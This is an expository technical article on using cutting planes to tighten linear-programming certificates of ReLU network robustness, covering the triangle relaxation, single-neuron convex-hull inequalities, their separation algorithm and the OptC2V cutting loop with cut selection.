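# Cutting planes for tightening linear-programming certificates of neural network robustness

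## The certification problem and the linear program that relaxes it

Cutting planes are linear inequalities that tighten an optimisation problem without excluding any genuine solution. For neural networks, they tighten a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The program's optimal value can provide a *certificate* of robustness, a proof that small changes to an input leave the network's prediction unchanged.

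Certificates are needed because of *adversarial examples*, inputs that differ very little from an ordinary input but make a classifier predict another class. Attack algorithms search for them, usually by following the gradient of the network's output. A failed search does not prove that none exist, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point to several defences that seemed to work when published but were later defeated by new attacks. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is easy to formalise the requirement that a small change should not alter the answer, but very hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog.

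### What a certificate must prove

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to get its *pre-activation* p. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, y = max(0, p), is the neuron's *post-activation*. The last layer has no ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

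Given an input x⁰ that the network classifies correctly and a number ε, the allowed perturbations in the maximum norm are those that change each coordinate by at most ε. In an image, each pixel value may therefore rise or fall by up to ε independently of the others. The allowed inputs form a box around x⁰, and they still form a box, possibly a smaller one, if pixel values must lie between 0 and 1.

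The *margin* against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The network is robust at x⁰ if the smallest margin over the box is positive for every rival, which for ten classes means nine minimisations. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put the problem in a standard form by adding a linear layer whose single output is the margin. A positive minimum proves that the network is robust against that rival, and if the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

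Certifying an input requires only a proven positive lower bound on the minimum, not its exact value. All the methods that follow compute a good lower bound with a manageable amount of computation. They are usually compared by *verified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies.

### An exact model of one ReLU

Everything in the minimisation is linear except the ReLUs. Suppose that for some neuron two numbers l and u enclose p for every input in the box, with l below zero and u above it. The *big-M formulation* then describes y = max(0, p) exactly, with the help of an indicator z that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off:

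- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ p
- y ≤ uz
- y ≤ p − l(1 − z)
- z is either 0 or 1

With z = 0, the third line forces y down to 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes y ≤ p − l, which always holds because p is never below l. With z = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ p, so y equals p and the first line requires p ≥ 0. The third line becomes y ≤ u. M traditionally denotes a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant, and here the constants are −l and u. Some earlier verifiers used the larger of the two in both places. Tjeng and colleagues kept them separate, which gives a tighter model.

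Writing these lines for every neuron turns certification into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose solvers exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of indicators.

### From the exact model to the triangle

The standard way to get a bound quickly is to let z take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. Its minimum cannot exceed the true minimum, because every real behaviour of the network is still a feasible solution.

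The indicator can also go altogether. Multiply y ≤ uz by −l and y ≤ p − l(1 − z) by u, both of them positive numbers, and add:

−ly + uy ≤ −luz + up − ul(1 − z) = u(p − l)

y ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l)

Eliminating z does not loosen the relaxation, because any p and y that satisfy this inequality, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p also satisfy all the big-M constraints with z = y/u. The three inequalities without z form the *triangle relaxation*. It goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and is also called the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's verifier. On a plot of y against p, it is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

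In a whole network, each z appears only in the constraints of its own neuron, so the z variables can be eliminated one neuron at a time. The relaxed big-M program and the triangle program therefore give the same bound, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Keeping z is still worthwhile because some useful cuts contain it, including many that mixed-integer solvers generate. A cut that links the z variables of several neurons cannot be written directly in a program without them.

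For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 1, the relaxed big-M constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ p, y ≤ z and y ≤ p + 1 − z, and the triangle's upper inequality is y ≤ (p + 1)/2. The relaxation is exact at p = −1 and p = 1. At p = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1/2, with the maximum at the fractional value z = 1/2. In general the error at p = 0 can reach −lu/(u − l), so widening the bounds to −2 and 2 doubles it to 1.

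### Where the bounds l and u come from

The constants l and u thus affect how tight the program is, and a verifier has to compute them before it can write the program down. The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic. To bound p from above, the verifier uses the upper bound of each incoming value with a positive weight and the lower bound of each with a negative weight; to bound p from below, it does the reverse. It starts from the input box and computes bounds one layer at a time.

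Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently, but not for later layers. A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is an example. It has two inputs between −2 and 2, two neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and an output equal to minus the sum of the two post-activations. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Each post-activation can reach 4, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, which is too low to prove the property. But the two post-activations cannot both be 4. The triangle inequalities, with l = −4 and u = 4, limit their sum to 4, so the linear program gives a lower bound of −4, which is the true minimum.

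A linear program can also supply l and u. For each neuron, a solver minimises and maximises p subject to the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers. These bounds are tighter but take much more computation, since every neuron needs two programs. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons where it leaves the sign of p undetermined. On one convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this took 3.44 seconds per image, against 7.66 when they used linear programs from the start. *Bound propagation*, which passes linear inequalities backwards through the layers without a solver, falls between interval arithmetic and linear programming in both computation and tightness.

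If the bounds l and u fix the sign of p, the ReLU can be removed from the problem. When u ≤ 0, the neuron is off for every allowed input and y = 0. When l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = p. Such neurons are *stable*, and a single linear equation describes each of them exactly. Only an *unstable* neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an indicator variable or the triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs largely because so many of them were stable over the small input boxes considered.

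### Why the exact answer is hard to get

A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it either certifies an input or produces a counterexample. The mixed-integer program is complete, and so is branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into on and off cases. An *incomplete* method may return "unknown". The triangle program is incomplete. A positive minimum is a certificate, but a negative one may come from values of y that no real input produces. In practice, a complete method that hits its time limit also leaves the input undecided, but giving it more time settles more inputs.

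Exact verification is *NP-hard*, so no complete method is fast on every network unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turns out to be easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short argument using the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each node i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge has two neurons with pre-activations xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ, whose post-activations sum to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network outputs the total over all edges. This total is convex in each input, so any input can be moved to at least one of its endpoints, 0 or 1, without lowering the total. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. These values divide the nodes into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between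 them. Maximising the output of this one-layer network exactly therefore solves maximum cut, a classic NP-hard problem.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, used a similar construction to show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness over any input region with an interior, so the hardness does not depend on the region being a box. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output ever reaches zero is NP-hard even for networks with a single input and layers of width four. Soltanalian adds that small random noise on the weights does not make the hard cases easy. These results all concern the worst case, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the problem need not be hard for typical trained networks.

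On the same construction, the triangle program can overestimate the true maximum. Every neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so when all inputs are 1/2, every p is 0, every y can be 1/2, and each edge contributes 1. The program's maximum is therefore the number of edges, whatever the graph. For three nodes, each joined to the other two, the program's maximum is 3, but the true maximum is 2. If a classifier's margin were 2.5 minus this output, its true minimum would be 0.5 and the network would be robust, but the triangle program's minimum would be −0.5, which doesn't show whether the network is robust.

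### The convex relaxation barrier

For some years it was unclear how much this looseness matters on trained networks, because the fast verifiers did not solve the triangle program exactly. They computed bounds that took less work but lay below its optimum, and better algorithms might have closed the gap. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Layer by layer, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every neuron, so that each triangle was as small as the earlier triangles allowed, and then solved one more program for each rival class. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

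The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures are bounds on the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or after some allowed perturbation. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gives a lower and an upper bound. The last two columns give upper bounds from the best triangle program and from Wong and Kolter's fast approximation to it. Verified accuracy is 100% minus an upper bound.

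| Training | ε | Mixed-integer, lower | Mixed-integer, upper | Best triangle program | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the linear program exactly helped, but it still missed many robust images. In the third row, the mixed-integer solver certified 65.63% of the test images and the best triangle program certified 38.41%, so at least 27% of the images were robust but the triangle program could not certify them. The shortfall is much smaller for networks trained to minimise a bound from this kind of relaxation, and was under three percentage points for the one in the last row.

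Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. This comparison of ε values is weaker evidence than the first, because it uses ten images from each set and some of the gap may be due to attacks that missed a closer adversarial example.

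They called the limit a *convex relaxation barrier* and proved that it also applies to methods that work with the dual of the problem. But it applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its own p. The triangle is the best convex description of one ReLU in isolation, but the values within a layer depend on the same inputs, and the box of bounds l and u ignores this. The smallest convex region containing the behaviour of the whole network would give the exact minimum, but Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that constructing it is no easier than the original verification problem. As a compromise, cutting planes add a few of the missing inequalities, chosen for the margin at hand.

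### Valid inequalities, cuts, separation and rounds

A *valid inequality* is a linear inequality that holds for every true behaviour of the network on the allowed inputs. It may involve inputs, pre-activations, post-activations and indicators from any layer. In the three-node example, the six post-activations always sum to at most 2, so this bound is a valid inequality.

A valid inequality is a *cut* if the current solution of the relaxation violates it. The solution above has a sum of 3, so the inequality cuts it off. Adding an inequality that the current solution already satisfies changes nothing, because that solution remains feasible and optimal. A verifier therefore chooses inequalities based on the current solution. It does not add every valid inequality because there may be exponentially many, and each one makes the program slower to solve.

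*Separation* is the task of finding an inequality in a given family that a given point violates, or showing that there is none (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*). If there is none, another family may still contain a cut. One *round* consists of solving the relaxation, separating its solution, adding the cuts and solving again. In the example, one round is enough. The new inequality limits the sum to at most 2, which raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5 and certifies the network. One round is seldom enough for real networks, and a cut may not improve the bound at all if an equally good solution satisfies it.

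In exact arithmetic, no valid inequality can make a certificate wrong. Let S be the set of all true behaviours of the network over the box and R the larger set that the relaxation allows. A valid inequality removes points from R but none from S, so what is left of R still contains S, and a minimum over it still cannot exceed the true minimum margin. Shrinking R also means that the bound can only rise or stay the same. After any number of rounds the order is therefore

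triangle bound ≤ bound with cuts ≤ true minimum margin

and if the middle number is positive, so is the last. A badly chosen cut wastes time and does no other harm. The guarantee does require that the inequality be valid and that l and u enclose p, and it says nothing about the rounding errors of a computer that solves the program in floating-point numbers.

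## Finding a violated inequality for a single neuron

Each round needs valid inequalities and a fast way to find one that the current solution violates. The simplest inequalities each describe a single neuron. The triangle is already the tightest convex description of a ReLU in terms of its pre-activation p, so a tighter description needs variables other than p. Anderson and colleagues use the individual inputs to the weighted sum that produces p. These are pixel values in the first layer and the previous layer's post-activations in later layers. Each input has known lower and upper bounds, so together the inputs lie in a box.

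### Where the triangle is loose

For a ReLU of one variable, the triangle is the graph's *convex hull*, the smallest convex region containing it (*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*, 2025). But a neuron computes p = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from n inputs, and the triangle allows the same values of y for every x that gives the same p. The convex hull of the points (x, y), with x anywhere in the box and y = max(0, p), can be much smaller than the region the triangle allows.

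The difference is easiest to see at a corner of the box. No corner is an average of other points in the box, so the hull contains only one value of y there, the neuron's true output. The triangle allows a range of values at a corner, unless p equals l or u.

Anderson and colleagues give the example y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and the relaxed big-M constraints are

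- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5
- y ≤ 0.5z
- y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z

At x = (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but y = 0.25 with z = 0.5 satisfies all four lines. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ excludes this point because it requires y ≤ 0 when x₂ = 0. It is also valid. If the neuron is off, y = 0 and the right side is not negative. If the neuron is on, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≤ x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0.5x₂, where the first inequality uses x₁ ≤ 1 and the second uses x₂ ≤ 1.

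By symmetry, y ≤ 0.5x₁ is also valid. The average of the two inequalities is y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂), which is the triangle's upper inequality for this neuron. The triangle therefore allows y to reach the average of 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂, while the hull limits it to the smaller of the two. The difference between these bounds is 0.25|x₁ − x₂|, which is zero when the inputs are equal and reaches 0.25 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1).

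The triangle's error can be far larger with more inputs. In a second example from Anderson and colleagues, a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, where n is even and there is no constant term. If half of the inputs are γ and the other half are −γ, then p = 0 and the true output is 0. The hull allows no other value, since this input is a corner of the box. The triangle has l = −γn and u = γn, so it allows y to reach −lu/(u − l) = γn/2. With 100 inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, that is an error of 5. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues restate this as a proposition that, for any number of inputs, there is a neuron for which the triangle exceeds the hull by an amount proportional to that number. Part of the growth is due to scale, since the neuron's largest possible output, γn, grows at the same rate. The error in this example is always half of that largest output.

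### The complete family

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues list every inequality that the hull needs, for any weights and any box. Their theorem uses these symbols:

- Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds of input xᵢ, and wᵢ is its weight.
- L̆ᵢ is the bound at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and Ŭᵢ is the bound at which it is largest. For a positive weight these are Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and for a negative weight they are the other way round.
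- I is a set of inputs, possibly empty.
- ℓ(I) is the value of p when every input in I is at L̆ᵢ and every other input is at Ŭᵢ.
- h is one more input, outside I.

With no inputs in I, ℓ(I) is the upper bound u that interval arithmetic gives. With all of them in I, it is the lower bound l. For an unstable neuron, the hull consists of all points in the box that satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ p and

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − L̆ᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₕ − L̆ₕ)/(Ŭₕ − L̆ₕ)

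for every pair (I, h) with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. Inputs with weight zero play no part.

Geometrically, ℓ(I) is the value of p at one corner of the box, and adding h to I moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner. The two conditions therefore give the family one inequality for each edge along which p goes from nonnegative to negative.

Rescaling makes the formula easier to read. Let tᵢ = (xᵢ − L̆ᵢ)/(Ŭᵢ − L̆ᵢ). This is 0 when input i makes p as low as it can and 1 when it makes p as high as it can. Let sᵢ = wᵢ(Ŭᵢ − L̆ᵢ), the total amount by which input i can raise p, which is always positive. Then p = l + Σsᵢtᵢ, and ℓ(I) is u minus the sᵢ of the inputs in I. The inequality becomes

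y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} sᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)tₕ

In the unit-square example both weights are 1, so each sᵢ is 1 and each tᵢ is xᵢ. The corner values are ℓ(∅) = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = −0.5. Only the empty set has ℓ(I) ≥ 0, and h can be either input. The sum over I is empty, so the inequalities are y ≤ 0.5x₁ for h = 1 and y ≤ 0.5x₂ for h = 2.

A neuron from the appendix of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues shows what a negative weight does. It has p = −1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1.5. Since raising x₁ lowers p, L̆₁ is 3 and Ŭ₁ is 0. The corner values are

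- ℓ(∅) = 2
- ℓ({1}) = −2.5
- ℓ({2}) = 0.5
- ℓ({1, 2}) = −4

Two pairs (I, h) qualify. With I empty and h = 1, the inequality is y ≤ 2(3 − x₁)/3, which simplifies to y ≤ 2 − (2/3)x₁. With I = {2} and h = 1, it is y ≤ x₂ + 0.5(3 − x₁)/3, which simplifies to y ≤ x₂ + 0.5 − x₁/6.

These families are small because the neurons have two inputs. A neuron with n nonzero weights has at least n qualifying pairs and at most ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉), and some neurons reach each limit. The upper limit is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

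### Why the family is complete

The lower boundary of the hull needs no new inequalities. The function max(0, p) is convex in x, so y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p already describe it.

For the upper boundary, fix an input x and ask how large y can be if (x, y) is an average of points on the neuron's graph. Some of those points have the neuron off and the others have it on. The best way to divide x between the two groups is the solution of a small linear program. Every linear program has a *dual*, a companion problem with the same optimal value, and here, after rescaling, the dual is to

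minimise Σsᵢtᵢαᵢ subject to Σsᵢαᵢ = u and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

This is a *fractional knapsack problem*. Each input i is an item of size sᵢ that adds tᵢ per unit of size to the objective, and αᵢ is the fraction of the item that goes into the knapsack. The task is to fill a capacity of u while minimizing the objective. The items can always fill the knapsack because their total size is u − l, which is greater than u since l is negative.

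The best strategy is the greedy one of adding items in increasing order of tᵢ until the knapsack is full. The items that go in whole form the set I, and ℓ(I) is the capacity they leave. The next item, h, does not fit, so only the fraction ℓ(I)/sₕ of it goes in. The objective value is Σ_{i∈I} sᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)tₕ, which is the right side of the inequality for (I, h). At every x, the height of the hull therefore equals the right side of some inequality in the family, so no further inequality can lower it.

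The inequality can be proved valid without duality. Suppose the items fill the knapsack exactly, in any order, with fractions αᵢ. The claim is that y ≤ Σsᵢtᵢαᵢ. If the neuron is off, y is 0 and the right side is not negative. If it is on, y = l + Σsᵢtᵢ, which exceeds the right side by l + Σsᵢtᵢ(1 − αᵢ). Since no tᵢ is above 1, this excess is at most l + Σsᵢ − Σsᵢαᵢ = u − u = 0. The order of the items therefore affects only how tight the inequality is, so a verifier that sorted them wrongly would get a weaker but still valid inequality.

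Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a second proof, which builds the upper boundary from the neuron's outputs at the corners of the box. In the unit-square example, the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) divides the square into two triangles. In the triangle where x₁ ≥ x₂, the outputs at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the only plane through them is y = 0.5x₂. The other triangle gives y = 0.5x₁. With n inputs, the box splits into n! pieces, one for each order of the tᵢ. For a ReLU, many of these pieces share the same plane, so the family, though large, has far fewer than n! members.

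### The separation algorithm

The greedy strategy is also the separation algorithm. Given an unstable neuron and the values of x and y in the current solution, it works as follows:

1. Leave out inputs with weight zero, and compute tᵢ and sᵢ for the rest.
2. Sort the inputs by tᵢ, smallest first.
3. Start with an empty set I and a remaining capacity of u. Go through the inputs in order. As long as sᵢ is no larger than the remaining capacity, add i to I and subtract sᵢ.
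4. Stop at the first input that does not fit. This input is h, and the remaining capacity is ℓ(I).
5. Compute v = Σ_{i∈I} sᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)tₕ. If y is greater than v, the inequality for (I, h) is a cut, and the solution violates no other inequality in the family by more. If y is at most v, the solution satisfies the whole family.

For example, a neuron has p = −1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, and the current solution has x = (1, 1.5) and y = 1.5, the largest value the triangle allows at that x. The sizes are s₁ = 4.5 and s₂ = 1.5, the capacity is u = 2, and the ratios are t₁ = 2/3 and t₂ = 1. Input 1 comes first and does not fit because s₁ > u, so I is empty, h = 1 and v = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The solution therefore violates y ≤ 2 − (2/3)x₁ by 1/6.

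At x = (1, 0.3), the order changes because t₂ is now 0.2. Input 2 goes in first and leaves a capacity of 0.5, and the algorithm stops at input 1. This selects the other inequality, which limits y to 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.63, while the triangle relaxation would allow 1.1.

Sorting takes O(n log n) time, and the other steps take O(n). The algorithm doesn't need a full sort, because it has to know which inputs come before h but not their order. An algorithm for the *weighted median* finds h by choosing a trial value of t, adding up the sizes of the inputs below it, and discarding the side that cannot contain h. If each pass discards about half of the remaining inputs, the total work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, which stays below 2n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this to prove an O(n) bound, although their own LP-based verifier sorts. With either version, separating every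 neuron once takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights in the network, as does computing the network's output for one image, and this is much less time than solving the linear program takes.

### The version with an indicator

The earlier version of the family, from Anderson and colleagues, keeps the indicator z. It has one inequality for every set I of inputs with nonzero weights:

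y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − L̆ᵢ(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} wᵢŬᵢ)z

In the rescaled variables this is

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} sᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)z

which is the inequality of the previous theorem with z in place of tₕ. There is no h to choose and no condition on the sign of ℓ(I). When z = 0, y is 0 and the right side is a sum of terms that cannot be negative. When z = 1, the right side is the value that p would have if every input outside I rose to its most favourable bound, so it cannot be less than p.

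Two members of the family are already in the big-M formulation. The empty set gives y ≤ uz, and the set of all inputs gives y ≤ p − l(1 − z). In the unit-square example, the remaining sets give y ≤ x₁ − 0.5z and y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z. At the point x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5, the right side of the second inequality is −0.25, so the point violates it by 0.5. Adding this inequality to y ≤ 0.5z eliminates z and gives 2y ≤ x₂, which is y ≤ 0.5x₂ again. Eliminating z in the same way from the inequalities for I and I ∪ {h} produces the whole family of inequalities without z.

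Anderson and colleagues prove that the big-M formulation together with these inequalities is *ideal*, which means that every corner of its linear relaxation has z equal to 0 or 1. A linear program over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner, so for a single neuron an LP solver can find the exact optimum of any linear objective without branching on z. A formulation is *sharp* if its relaxation gives the convex hull once z is projected out. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but not every sharp formulation is ideal. The big-M formulation is ideal for a ReLU of one variable, but for the unit-square neuron it is not even sharp. Dropping any one of the 2ⁿ inequalities would loosen the relaxation.

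Separation is even simpler here. Putting input i into I adds sᵢtᵢ to the right side, and leaving it out adds sᵢz. The verifier therefore minimizes the right side by including exactly the inputs with tᵢ < z. It decides each input independently, so separation needs no sorting and takes O(n) time.

An older formulation is also ideal and has few inequalities, but it splits every input into an "off" part and an "on" part, so each neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs. For an MNIST network with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it would need 89,384 continuous variables, versus 984 for the big-M formulation. On the larger of two networks that Anderson and colleagues tested, the commercial solver Gurobi could not solve even the linear relaxation of this older formulation in 30 minutes.

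As Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out, eliminating z does not loosen the relaxation of a single neuron. It also saves one variable per neuron and makes the inequalities usable in bound propagation, which works with x and y alone. The version with z suits a mixed-integer solver, which branches on z.

### How a verifier uses so many inequalities

In each round, the separation algorithm returns at most one inequality per unstable neuron, so the verifier never writes down the whole family. After ten rounds on a network with 200 unstable neurons, the linear program has at most 2,000 extra inequalities, even if each neuron's family contains more than 10³⁰.

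Leaving out the other inequalities does not loosen the final bound, provided that the rounds continue until separation finds no violated inequality. The solution then satisfies every inequality in every neuron's family, so it is also optimal for the linear program that contains them all.

Instead of a list of the constraints, the *ellipsoid method* for linear programming needs only a procedure that takes a point and returns a constraint that the point violates, if there is one. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues conclude that, because separation is fast, a verifier can solve the program with all the single-neuron inequalities in polynomial time if the weights are rational numbers. They describe this as efficient "at least in a theoretical sense", and their own verifier adds cuts to a program that Gurobi solves.

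Similar results hold for other kinds of neurons. Anderson and colleagues give an ideal formulation with O(n) separation for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. For a neuron that outputs the largest of several weighted sums, as in max pooling, their formulation is sharp, but they prove it ideal only for two sums. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) extends the method to S-shaped activation functions such as the logistic sigmoid. For these functions, the hull has curved parts that no finite list of linear inequalities can describe, but a recursive formula computes its boundary at any given point using at most n calculations with functions of one variable. The formula also provides a linear inequality to cut off a point outside the hull.

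### Exact for one neuron, over a box

The theorem gives the exact hull of one neuron, assuming its inputs can take any values in the box. Anderson and colleagues note that combining single-neuron formulations into a network need not preserve properties such as being ideal.

The first is that only the network's inputs range over a whole box. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, two post-activations each range from 0 to 4, but whenever one is positive the other is 0. If a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 5), its true output is therefore always 0. Over the box, however, its pre-activation could reach 3, and the exact hull allows an output of 1.5 when y₁ = y₂ = 2. A linear program that includes the first layer's triangles limits y₁ + y₂ to 4, so u = −1 and the neuron is stable. More generally, a triangle built from tighter values of l and u can exclude points that the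 single-neuron family allows, so a verifier should keep the triangle inequalities when it adds cuts from the family.

The other reason is that neurons share inputs, which matters even in the first layer. In the three-node maximum-cut example, each neuron has p = xᵢ − xⱼ with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the theorem gives y ≤ xᵢ and y ≤ 1 − xⱼ. When every input is 1/2, these inequalities allow every output to be 1/2, as the triangle does. The program's maximum stays at 3, although the true maximum is 2, and the network remains uncertified.

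The hull of each single neuron contains an output of 1/2 at this point, because 1/2 is the average of the true outputs at xᵢ = 1, xⱼ = 0 and at xᵢ = 0, xⱼ = 1. The joint hull of all six neurons does not contain these outputs, because they would have to be averages over inputs at which each pair of nodes has opposite values, and three nodes cannot all be opposite to one another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) groups the many-input hull with relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, since both go beyond the triangle relaxation. They differ in this example because the inequality that certifies the network limits the sum of all six outputs to 2, and no combination of single-neuron inequalities implies it.

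## Running the cutting rounds and deciding when to stop

Separation finds cuts for one solution of the linear program. A verifier also needs rules for choosing which programs to solve, which cuts to add and how many rounds to run. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a deliberately simple version of the full procedure, called OptC2V (C2V stands for "Cut-to-Verify").

### The loop

A program for the margin needs bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and cuts can improve these bounds as well as the margin. OptC2V therefore runs the loop at each neuron, from the first layer to the last:

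1. Compute l and u by interval arithmetic and bound propagation. If they fix the sign of p, replace the ReLU with a linear equation and go to the next neuron.
2. Otherwise, maximise p in the linear program that contains the triangles of all earlier unstable neurons.
3. Run the separation algorithm at each of those earlier neurons, using the values in the solution.
4. Add every inequality that the solution violates by more than 10⁻⁵.
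5. Solve the program again, starting from the previous solution.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to three rounds. Record the final value as u, unless interval arithmetic gave a smaller one.
7. Discard the cuts and minimise p in the same way to get l.

The verifier handles the margins last. The bounds on hidden neurons depend only on the input box, so the verifier computes them once per image and reuses them for every rival class.

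Most of the computation comes from the number of programs to solve. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that, even without cuts, solving two programs per neuron scales badly to large, deep networks. With three rounds of cuts, each program may need up to four solves, so a network with 1,600 hidden neurons could need 12,800 solves per image if all of them were unstable. Neurons within a layer do not depend on one another, so a verifier can process them in parallel, although OptC2V does not.

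### Solving again after adding cuts

The *simplex method* solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of its feasible region. It describes each corner by a *basis*, which determines the constraints that hold there with equality. At the final corner, a test on the basis proves that no feasible point has a better objective value.

A cut makes this corner infeasible, but the basis still passes the optimality test, so the *dual simplex method* can start from that basis. It keeps the test satisfied at every step while it removes the violations, and it often needs only a few steps when the new solution is close to the old one. Each basis it visits provides a valid bound, so an interrupted solve is still usable.

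Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that dual simplex solved these linear programs faster than the alternatives. But dual simplex can take exponential time in the worst case, so OptC2V lacks the polynomial-time guarantee that another algorithm would provide.

### Choosing the cuts

The tolerance in step 4 excludes inequalities whose violation might only be solver error, since Gurobi by default accepts constraints violated by up to 10⁻⁶. OptC2V adds every inequality it finds whose violation exceeds the tolerance. For a neuron in the eighth layer of a network with 100 neurons per layer, it could add 2,100 cuts in three rounds.

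Mixed-integer solvers generate a pool of cuts in each round, score them and add only some, because too many cuts slow down the linear program and make it numerically unstable (*Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, 2024).

The size of the violation is a poor score because it depends on how the inequality is written: multiplying both sides by ten makes the violation ten times larger. A common alternative is *efficacy*, which *Cutting Plane Selection with Analytic Centers and Multiregression* (2022) defines as the shortest distance from the current solution to the cut's hyperplane. For a cut a·v ≤ b and a solution v̂, it is

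(a·v̂ − b)/‖a‖

where v contains all the program's variables. Another score is *objective parallelism*, the cosine of the angle between the coefficients of the cut and those of the objective. A cut that faces the objective squarely seems more likely to move the bound.

According to *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming* (2023), version 8.0 of the solver SCIP ranks cuts by a weighted sum of efficacy (weight 0.9), objective parallelism (0.1), and the share of integer variables in the cut (0.1). It takes the cut with the highest total, removes the remaining cuts that are too nearly parallel to it, and repeats. Two nearly parallel cuts exclude almost the same region, so keeping both adds computation with little benefit.

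*A Context-Aware Cutting Plane Selection Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) lowers the scores of parallel cuts instead of removing them. It also considers a density filter, which rejects cuts that involve too many variables, and cites preliminary results that favour a limit of 40%. That limit could be a problem for certification. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a cut for a first-layer neuron may involve all 784 pixels and one post-activation, or 80% of the program's 984 variables.

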